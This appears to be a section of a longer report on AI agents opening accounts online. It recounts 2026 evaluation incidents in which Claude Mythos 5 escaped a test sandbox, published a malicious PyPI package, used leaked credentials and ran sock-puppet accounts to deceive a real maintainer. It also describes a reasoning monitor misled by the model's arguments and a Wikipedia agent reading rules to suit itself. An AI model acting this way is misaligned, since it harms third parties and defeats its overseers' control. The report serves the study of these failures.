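Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July 2026 and published a much longer alignment assessment in September. The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside partner had built the exercise around a fictional company. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt didn't list which systems were in scope. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, which is standard in such tests.

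The session lasted 1,881 actions. At action 30, the model reached the real internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise. According to a document in the exercise, an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, and nobody had yet registered that package's name on PyPI. By action 69, the model had decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the employee's computer to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's builders intended this solution but considers it plausible, and it would have been acceptable in a sealed copy of the internet.

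The model needed a PyPI account to publish anything, and an email address to open the account. It tried many email providers from action 85 to about action 300, then spent roughly 260 actions looking for a phone number, which it needed to register an address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Those attempts failed, but it eventually got a mailbox and the PyPI account. It published the package around action 1,400, about 1,300 actions, or 70% of the session, after deciding to do so.

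Anthropic released the transcript, which is 1,022 pages long (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). About 150 of those pages, or 15%, were spent on CAPTCHAs, according to Inc. Russia. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* describes failures on distorted letters, then on pictures of crocodiles and frogs. At one point the model wrote, "SO WHAT THE HELL IS WRONG WITH THE ANSWERS?"

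The checks delayed the model for a long time, but nobody was watching to make use of the delay. Anthropic found the run only afterwards, when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

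Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, but an outsider found the package independently. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, says that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified it as "mlflow-ui".

### What the model wrote about being in a simulation

In the reasoning it wrote between actions, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as simulated. The sign-up page strongly suggested otherwise. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

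In July, Anthropic attributed the incident to Claude mistaking real targets for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, conceding that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers paused a copy of the run at action 81 and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was proceeding anyway. It added that registering a throwaway account wasn't itself the harmful act, and that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In the original run, when it had to provide a phone number, it went looking for one. The two runs are separate samples, so the model didn't break a promise, but its answer shows why agents can't be relied on to stop at a sign-up page. An agent can regard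 the account as harmless preparation and put off the real decision.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access during a hacking exercise so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise, in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI had the developers' hacking filters switched off to measure the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

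| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate varied by model, from 21% of runs for Mythos 5 to none for five other models. The interval is too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

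In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had already tried the intended methods and failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions had put the intended route off limits, so the exercise was close to impossible within the rules. The model noticed that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, and searched there for the project it thought the machine downloaded software from. It picked a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

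Mythos 5 proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. When one of the people who maintain the project challenged it, the model created several fake identities to press for approval and told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused again and the model ran out of time. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

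One account was enough to publish a package on PyPI, but the extra accounts on GitHub were useful only because the maintainer might take them for independent people. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker after he asked a question, whereas Mythos 5 invented people to influence someone who hadn't asked anything.

### How many of the 19 actions involved new accounts

The 8.2% is the share of runs in which an agent overstepped in any way, so it isn't a sign-up rate. AISI's report highlights four behaviours, and only one, the campaign against the maintainer, clearly involved new accounts. Two others, sending harmful files and messages to real people and planting instructions for other people's AI coding tools, may or may not have required them. In the fourth, agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so an operator who checked each run separately for new registrations would have missed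 the accounts they were using.

The one GPT-5.6 Sol run may be another case. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos 5 made sock puppet accounts to socially engineer developers* reports that Sol also created fraudulent accounts. AISI's post attributes two actions to Sol but doesn't describe them, so this claim depends on VentureBeat's report. At least one run therefore included an unsanctioned sign-up, and at least two did if VentureBeat is right.

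### OpenAI's agents

In another 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's security evaluations. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. According to its summary, the models "communicated through unauthorized channels", exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third-party systems.

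The summary documents unauthorised messages and break-ins but no account registration. The unauthorised channels may have been part of OpenAI's shared infrastructure rather than outside websites, and an agent can sometimes leave a message on a site without an account or with someone else's login. So the incident doesn't belong with the PyPI and GitHub cases.

### Why the agents went this far

Anthropic and AISI both found evidence that a mistaken belief that nothing was real does not fully explain why Mythos 5 registered on PyPI and argued with a maintainer. That belief is the most charitable explanation, since both actions would be reasonable in a game.

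Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the original had clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The model could understand the evidence, but it interpreted it differently once it had a plan.

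The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to PyPI, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless."

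Whether the model believed the host was live did make some difference. When the researchers inserted a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

In replays of the GitHub incident, reported by Infobae, Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Adding the warning before the attack reduced the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real.

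AISI's own results are more worrying. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI edited the summary of the model's progress to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. The two teams may have placed or worded their warnings differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on AISI's experiments, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. The Indian Express adds that the model's wrong justifications all favoured the conclusion that the targets were simulated. If the model had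 been honestly confused, it would probably also have mistaken some simulated targets for real ones.

AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, and a misconfigured prompt had made some of its runs look unsolvable. But it also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

The best evidence on pressure comes from a different Anthropic model, an internal research model that broke into strangers' systems after its practice target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with one change to the instructions, adding a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. At a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. Giving an agent a way to stop seems to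 help most before it has found something else to try.

A third possibility is that the agents disregarded limits, but this is harder to judge because neither operator had written the relevant limit down. Anthropic's prompt defined no scope, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people. By the test of what a goal permits, opening an account on a site the operator thinks the agent can't reach is neither ordered nor forbidden. Mythos 5's edits to its own GitHub posts suggest that it knew it was doing wrong, though an agent that thought it was deceiving a simulated maintainer might have done the same.

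Anthropic replayed episodes in which Mythos 5 took harmful actions, inserting near those points a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

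A model several steps into a plan seems to become surer that the plan is harmless and less responsive to instructions, which makes the three explanations hard to separate. Anthropic saw this when it paused the PyPI run at many points and asked the model about real-world effects. Shortly after the model chose PyPI, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that real systems might be affected. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

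Part of the drop came after the system condensed the model's history to save space, as the Village's system also does. This fits Kozobarich's observation that shortened notes keep the conclusions and lose the doubts. But after a second condensing, the figure jumped back to about 40%, so the effect isn't consistent.

### The comparison with the Village

Sage's staff have compared their 27 agents with OpenAI's roughly 1,200. The Village's agents always run with hacking safeguards on, and every prompt includes an address they can contact for help. OpenAI's agents had no such way to reach the researchers. Anthropic's research model readily quit when it could, so this difference may matter a good deal.

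The staff also report that Village agents haven't turned to desperate strategies when given impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty. They guess this is because nobody rewards or selects these agents for succeeding, and the agents probably know it, which is plausible but untested. The staff's claim that no agent stepped out of bounds over poverty is generous, since the run of emails with false claims began with that goal, though those agents broke no instruction from Sage.

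The staff admit that they used hindsight to pick the Village observations that matched OpenAI's incident. They were also writing about OpenAI's agents, so their comparison applies to Mythos 5 only by analogy.

### What changed, and what carries over to ordinary use

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, before it had finished analyzing the incidents. It has since described more thorough monitoring, sturdier test environments, and requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It also added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AISI is building finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that each exercise can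 be solved by the intended route.

In a simulated copy of the PyPI test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic treats this result cautiously because the models said each time that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The GitHub replays raised a similar problem. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

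These figures can't be used to predict how often agents in ordinary use open accounts nobody wanted, because both operators had asked for a cyberattack, with the usual filters off and in a setting that gave the model some reason to think it was playing a game. OpenAI likewise described AISI's tests as "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the PyPI attack, and AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

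The filters are less reassuring about sign-ups than about hacking, because they are designed to detect attacks, and registering on a forum under an invented name isn't one. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran such a monitor on the PyPI transcript, the monitor concluded from the model's own arguments that the environment was simulated.

The momentum effect seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to ordinary use, where agents also work through long tasks. An operator who wants no new accounts could put that rule in the prompt, but Anthropic's replays suggest that the agent should be reminded of it just before reaching a sign-up page.

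## How have platforms treated accounts run by agents?

A platform that finds an agent behind an account can suspend the account, block its logins, label it as a bot, or leave it alone. Platforms have done all four to the Village's agents, usually without explanation. The table adds two cases from outside the Village.

| Response | Account | Date | Reason, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | o1 on Reddit | By 16 April 2025 | Being a bot |
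| Suspension | Gemini 2.5 Pro on Twitter | June 2025 | Unknown |
| Suspension | ElizaOS on X | June 2025 | Breaking the rules for automated access |
| Suspension | A Village account on Static.app | 23 October 2025 | Unknown |
| Suspension | Gemini 3.1 Pro on Twitter | Probably after July 2026 | Unknown |
| Editing block | TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia | March 2026 | Running an unapproved bot |
| Login block | o1 on Twitter | By 16 April 2025 | "Suspicious login" |
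| Network block | Several Village agents on Reddit | 27–28 October 2025 | "Network security" |
| Bot label | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Effective Altruism Forum | April 2026 | Name ends in "(bot)" |
| Toleration | Claude Opus 4.5 on Substack | Late 2025 to at least July 2026 | Unknown |

### Suspensions, blocks and labels

Reddit has been the most consistent in blocking agents. After suspending o1, it kept out every agent that tried to promote the poverty-benefits tool in October 2025. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents had written a template for each forum and planned to launch at 2 p.m. on 27 October. Grok 4 found that it couldn't post and asked for a human helper, who never came. The next day three more agents tried, and all got the same notice about network security. One agent tried to register a "throw-away account", but Reddit blocked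 its access to the sign-up form. The agent may only have been testing how far the block reached. If it meant to post from the new account, it was trying to get around a refusal it had just received.

Twitter's reasons are less clear. The summary of the first fundraiser doesn't make clear whether Twitter suspended the campaign's two accounts or the agents just lost the passwords, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's suspension may have had nothing to do with its tweeted password. AI Digest's profile *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes an account that posted about retro gaming with the goal of gaining followers and had about 145 when Twitter suspended it. The profile gives no date, but the staff handed out individual goals in July 2026. It also describes the agent's reliance on scripts, loops and batches of posts, which could set off a spam filter.

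On 23 October 2025, after other ways of putting the benefits tool online had failed, the agents tried Static.app, a web host, which suspended their account immediately. The speed suggests an automatic check on new accounts, since nobody would have had time to complain about the content.

X did give a reason for suspending the account of ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents. ElizaOS's *Tackling Twitter Suspension with Resilient Community Solutions!* (2025) attributes the suspension to violations of the rules for X's API, the interface through which programs use the service. The project responded by moving its Twitter software to a plan costing $200 a month, so X was willing to allow some automated use for a fee. The suspended account was the project's official one, with 149,000 followers, and the note doesn't make clear how much of it an agent ran.

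The Effective Altruism Forum let agents post under a label, such as the "(bot)" in Claude Sonnet 4.6's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an address ending in "-bot" and signed its comments as an AI Village agent. It isn't clear whether the forum asked for these labels or the agents chose them. Readers downvoted Gemini's updates, a milder response than a ban by the platform would have been.

Tolerating an agent's account is the hardest response to interpret. Substack may have no objection to Claude Opus 4.5 publishing a newsletter under its own model name, or nobody there may have reviewed the account.

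### The agent that wrote for Wikipedia

The fullest public record of a platform dealing with an agent comes from Wikipedia, where volunteer editors discuss such decisions openly. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the Wikipedia newsletter The Wikipedian, reconstructs the case.

An account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. It worked on AI safety and long-term forecasting and wrote several new articles, including one on Long Bets that The Wikipedian considers competent enough to survive a casual review. On 6 March, the volunteers who check every new article flagged the Long Bets article as AI-generated. The account soon replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and added a notice to its user page saying so. An administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account.

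The block was based on Wikipedia's bot policy, which prohibits unapproved bots and also allows sanctions against their operators. The reasons given in the May 2024 version are that bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. The agent had also broken a Wikipedia guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

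Barrientos's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* attributes the ban to "new anti-bot rules", but editors adopted the stricter guideline on AI text on 20 March, two weeks after volunteers flagged the account.

As tom wrote in *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed* (2026), the agent knew that a bot account needed formal approval before editing autonomously, but it used an ordinary user account because it reasoned that this was different. It later described that reading as the one "that let me keep editing". In February it had blogged about another agent, which had published an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code, and had proposed a 48-hour pause after any provocation. That pause would not have applied here because nobody had provoked the agent. It now recommends distrusting any interpretation of a rule that happens to remove an obstacle.

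That describes the error well, though it is a model's explanation of its own behaviour, and the same post makes a doubtful claim. The agent writes that it had been editing "for weeks" before the block, but by The Wikipedian's dates, volunteers flagged it within days of its first edits.

A blocked account can normally still write on its own talk page, and the dispute continued there. Lebleu returned less than a week later to ask what the agent was for. It answered at length and named its operator unprompted, a further problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing people's identities. An editor posted a string of characters meant to shut the agent down by triggering Claude's safety features. The agent had gone quiet after an earlier attempt with the same kind of string, but this time it filed a complaint accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", of harassment for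 using the string, and of attacking a private individual by asking who ran it. Administrators then revoked its access to the talk page.

The editor searched the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. That would explain why the string failed the second time. The agent may have gone silent the first time for another reason, since the block came at about the same moment.

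The agent, tom, then wrote about the block on its blog. In *The Interrogation* (2026), it called the block "Fair" because it hadn't applied for approval and had been editing at scale. It objected that editors then asked about it and its operator and barely mentioned the edits. The post doesn't mention the conduct complaint. The headline of 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* calls the agent's blog posts "angry", which is stronger than their wording.

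### What the operator said

The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial technology company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), he told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent does unprompted.

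ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports from the same interview that Jacobs first asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. After a few edits, he let it work alone and stopped following the details. He accepted that editors might want to block it, but thought they went too far in trying to manipulate the agent and find out who he was. He expects such agents to become normal and wants editors to find more constructive ways of dealing with them. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that Jacobs similarly told Nieman Lab that the community was burying its head in the sand.

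The agent's operator, Jacobs, probably allowed the sign-up, because editing Wikipedia under a name requires an account. The agent reports that when it told Jacobs it had been blocked, he said he wouldn't have stopped it, since Wikipedia should judge accounts on the quality of their edits. But Jacobs had stopped checking that quality himself, which left the review to volunteers. He told 404 Media that some of the articles were quite strange.

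### Can an agent that discloses itself follow the rules?

Agents can now edit Wikipedia only in a narrow way. An operator can apply for approval to run a bot on a designated task, but the guideline of 20 March forbids using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors approved the guideline by 40 votes to 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Its two exceptions, for copyediting one's own writing and for help with translation, are written for human editors. An approved agent might still do maintenance that adds no generated text.

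Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, says in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could match. The earlier rules were written for fast, simple bots. As The Wikipedian points out, TomWikiAssist edited at about a human pace, so a limit on speed alone would not have caught it.

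Commercial platforms have set different rules for automated accounts. GitHub's terms have for years barred accounts registered by automated methods, but they allow a "machine account" that a person sets up and is responsible for. An account issued by Sage fits that description better than one an agent registers for itself. X has long offered a label that ties an automated account to the person running it, but its automation rules forbid scripts that operate the website instead of using the API. An agent that uses a browser could therefore carry the label and still break the rules. Reddit has long hosted openly automated accounts that use its API. All three companies revise their terms often.

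None of these rules settles what happens when an agent uses a person's existing account. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in US federal court over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permissions. The central question is whether the agent needs the platform's consent as well as the customer's.

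### How sites recognise an agent

To enforce any of these rules, a platform has to notice the agent. Wikipedia's volunteers did so by recognising a style of writing, while most sites rely on technical traits, known together as a fingerprint.

A site can see some of these traits before the page loads. The network address shows roughly where a connection comes from and whether it belongs to a data centre. The visitor's software also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which varies between programs. After the page loads, a script can read details of the browser, such as the screen size, the number of processor cores and the permissions it grants.

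Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much each kind of trait reveals about a visitor. They built test sites, most of them behind common defences, and in January and February 2026 visited them with six agents, older automation tools, and ordinary browsers that they operated by hand. They excluded failed visits, which left 1,383. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the fingerprints (leaving out the simplest scrapers) and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

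| Traits the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encryption set-up | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Cloud agents were the easiest to recognise, because their makers give every copy the same environment. ChatGPT Agent, for example, had a screen size no other visitor had. Agents on a user's own computer share the user's IP address and often the user's browser, so only the browser details reliably distinguished them from a person.

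All six agents were identifiable, but two of them, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, still got past every defence on the test sites when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The defences were evidently not using all the available information. Several agents also offered a "stealth" mode meant to make them less conspicuous, but it often made them easier to detect.

Sites can also detect agents by their behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues suggesting that an agent's behaviour on a page reveals it more clearly than its browser does. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) identify the model behind an agent by asking multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as picking a colour of the rainbow. In 20 trials each, two models always chose red and two others always chose blue. Ten such questions identified the right model among 25 with 99.0% average accuracy.

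Yan and colleagues present their method as a threat to agents rather than a tool for moderators. A site that knows which model an agent uses can choose an attack that works on that model, or show the agent false prices that human visitors never see. An agent that names its model gives sites the same information, so a cautious operator has one legitimate reason not to disclose the model.

### What mistakes cost people

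The 99.3% figure is weak evidence of how often such a system would turn away a person. Most of the classifier's errors on browser details came from confusing two modes of the same agent. The human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux laptops, running Chrome and Firefox. The study didn't test whether the classifier would mistake people with old phones, unusual browsers or shared office connections for bots. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other browsers and operating systems.

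A platform that wrongly refused one person in a thousand would turn away 1,000 of every million people who tried to sign up. Fayolle and colleagues found that combining several defences stopped most automated tools, but warned that a series of CAPTCHAs may make a site much harder for legitimate visitors to use.

People who lose an account through a platform's mistake depend on the appeals process. In *False TOS Suspension*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer who says they had bought a year's subscription to Gemini Pro reports getting an access warning during personal work and having to guess why. Another suspects that appeals are automated and expects a second false positive to lead to a ban. These complaints are unverified and concern existing accounts, not sign-ups.

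### Should platforms block every agent?

The main argument for blocking all agents is that they create work for volunteers. An agent can write an article in minutes, and a volunteer has to check it. Because agents can run all day, as Lebleu points out, even well-meant ones could use up the time of the people who maintain a site. A platform also can't verify most of what an agent tells it. During the Wikipedia dispute, some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be a bot, and one replied that it made no difference to how they should respond.

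A label doesn't restrain an agent either. The flood of comments on ClawPrint came from a writer openly named "Opus".

One argument for admitting agents that identify themselves is that a blanket ban would remove them but miss the agents that hide. Lebleu, who blocked TomWikiAssist, told 404 Media that editors had been lucky that it operated openly, because other agents have reason to hide when disclosure leads to a ban. Blocking also hurts people who use agents for ordinary errands. Fayolle and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a train ticket, which a site's administrator may well want to allow.

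The Wikipedia cases support the argument about incentives only in part. Volunteers had flagged TomWikiAssist's writing before it disclosed anything, so disclosure wasn't what exposed it, though it did make the block easy to justify. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used connections that made it look like a home user. They blocked it too, despite this concealment. But agents that hid successfully would not appear in these reports, and nobody knows how many there are.

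The better policy depends on who has to do the checking. Wikipedia's strict rule seems justified because volunteers have to deal with every careless operator. A shop already has a logged-in customer's name, address and means of payment, so refusing an agent the customer sends to buy something mostly inconveniences the customer. On a forum, a visible label alone did not solve ClawPrint's problem, but a label combined with a limit on how much each account can post would.

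Platforms that want to admit honest agents also need defences that recognise them. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, only ChatGPT Agent identified itself, by attaching a signature to its requests. It passed the other defences, but Cloudflare's Turnstile left it stuck on a verification page. The two agents that passed every defence did not sign their requests. The researchers suspect that something in the information ChatGPT Agent's browser sent caused the problem, though not necessarily the signature.

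## Are websites building sign-ups meant for agents?

Some companies now accept agents without requiring them to pass as people. Moltbook and a scheme from Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe connect an account to a person responsible for it. Signed requests identify the software making them. Reverse CAPTCHAs test whether a model is taking part, using tasks meant to be easy for language models and hard for people or simple scripts. Other companies sell mailboxes that agents can use to get through ordinary sign-up forms.

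### Moltbook's claim by a post on X

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and explained its sign-up procedure on its home page, which Willison reproduced. The owner sends the agent a link to the site's instructions. The agent signs up and sends back a claim link, and the owner posts on X to verify ownership.

The post proves that someone with an X account was willing to claim the agent. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's case, that person was a stranger with no control over it. X accounts can be free and anonymous, so the proof is weak. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, sorted 7,807 agents into groups by how regularly they posted. Depending on the group, 18.3% to 28.5% of the agents had an owner with no followers on X. Li calls these burner accounts, though a real person who rarely uses X may also have no followers.

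The procedure also let one person claim hundreds of agents. The security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database, which the site had left open, and found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per person. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that nothing limited how fast anyone could register more.

That average is probably misleading. On 29 April 2026, Moltbook listed 204,940 human-verified agents among 2,888,068 registered, or about 7%. If unclaimed agents were as common in January, most of the 1.5 million had no owner, and a typical owner had far fewer than 88. Many accounts were also idle. David Holtz of Columbia Business School said in ABC News' *An AI-only social network now has more than 1.6M 'users'* (2026) that tens of thousands of agents had posted.

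Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, often 12 seconds apart. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security firm, concluded that Moltbook was a fairly small network "likely amplified by automation and multi-account orchestration", according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*.

The open database also broke the link between owners and agents, because it contained every agent's login key, claim token and verification code. Anyone who found it could post as any agent. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently. Moltbook closed the holes by 1 February and, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, reset all the keys. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had joined from the Village in January, so its key was probably exposed too.

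A claim also didn't prove that an AI wrote the posts. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to tell an agent's post from one by a person posing as an agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own, because the software behind most Moltbook agents activates them on a schedule. By that measure, 26.5% of the agents posted regularly enough to seem autonomous, 36.8% seemed to have people prompting them, and the rest were unclear. This evidence is indirect, since an agent on an unreliable computer would also post irregularly.

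Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah describing the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Digital Today reports that the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do, and AiNews adds that agents have no legal standing on the platform. A complainant can therefore blame the owner, but the terms don't make the owner any easier to find. In Gemini's case, it is also unclear whether the responsible user would be Sage or the supporter who claimed it.

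Moltbook's procedure admitted honest agents, including two from the Village, but it would have done little to stop a malicious agent with access to an X account.

### How Cloudflare and Stripe open an account

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe introduced a scheme that lets a coding agent obtain hosting, a domain name and other services for a user who is already logged in to Stripe. Cloudflare (2026) divides the process into discovery, authorisation and payment.

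In discovery, the agent uses Stripe's software to look through a catalogue of services and chooses the ones the user's request needs. The user might ask only for a working app on a new domain, without having heard of the company that will host it.

During authorisation, Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one automatically and returns a credential, which Stripe's software stores for the agent to use. If an account already exists, the user sees a prompt to grant access to it.

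Stripe handles payment by sending Cloudflare a token that Cloudflare can use to bill the user, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider, so an agent using five providers could spend $500 a month.

Cloudflare says the only step a human must take is accepting its terms of service. This is true only if the user's Stripe account is already set up with a payment method, because otherwise the agent has to ask for one.

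The account belongs to the user, who has accepted the terms and pays the bills, so it is clear who has agreed when an agent ticks the box. Google's single sign-on also identifies an account holder, but the Stripe scheme adds a means of payment and a spending limit.

Sage could have used such a scheme when the agents built their personal websites. It would not have helped them raise money on JustGiving or post on Reddit unless those sites had also joined. If PyPI had accepted only accounts that another company vouched for, Mythos 5 could not have registered with just a mailbox. But it had searched for payment credentials during that run, so it might also have tried to use someone else's login. The scheme identifies the customer but does not show whether the customer knows what the agent is doing.

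How well this works depends on which company does the vouching. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role. A payments company has strong reasons to know its customers, but a platform that accepts anyone with an email address can vouch for little more than that address.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol for proving which agent, or which company's agent, sent a request to a website. The operator or provider keeps a secret key and registers a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copies only the agent's name or browser details can't produce a valid signature.

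Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a Web Bot Auth signature authenticates an identity but doesn't show that a language model is taking part, since a simple script can use the same key. The signature may not identify the user either. When ChatGPT Agent signs a request, the site can attribute it to OpenAI's product but not to the customer who asked for it. For shopping, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth to let merchants link a registered agent to a consumer.

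Google is connecting its reCAPTCHA service to Web Bot Auth but doesn't regard a trusted identity as sufficient. Zhen and Hamilton (2025), in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, say that a traditional security system can't distinguish 10,000 customers who each send an agent to buy one item from a scalper who sends 10,000 agents to buy the whole stock. Zhen and Hamilton propose also judging what each agent does and, when the risk seems high, asking the user to scan a QR code with a phone. Google says the scan shows that a unique human is present and costs too much to fake at scale. An agent running an errand could ask its user to scan the code, but the Village's agents would have needed the staff to do it.

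Signatures would help an honest fundraising agent only if the site's operators wanted to admit it. Reddit, for example, could have let Sage's signed agents through its network block while still refusing others. But a recognised signature doesn't guarantee entry, as the case of ChatGPT Agent at Cloudflare's Turnstile shows.

An agent can avoid identification by leaving its requests unsigned, and a site can't require signatures from everyone because people's browsers don't provide them. So Web Bot Auth alone would not have stopped the PyPI registration. But if the test's operators had signed the model's traffic, PyPI could have traced the account to them at once.

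### Tests that only a model should pass

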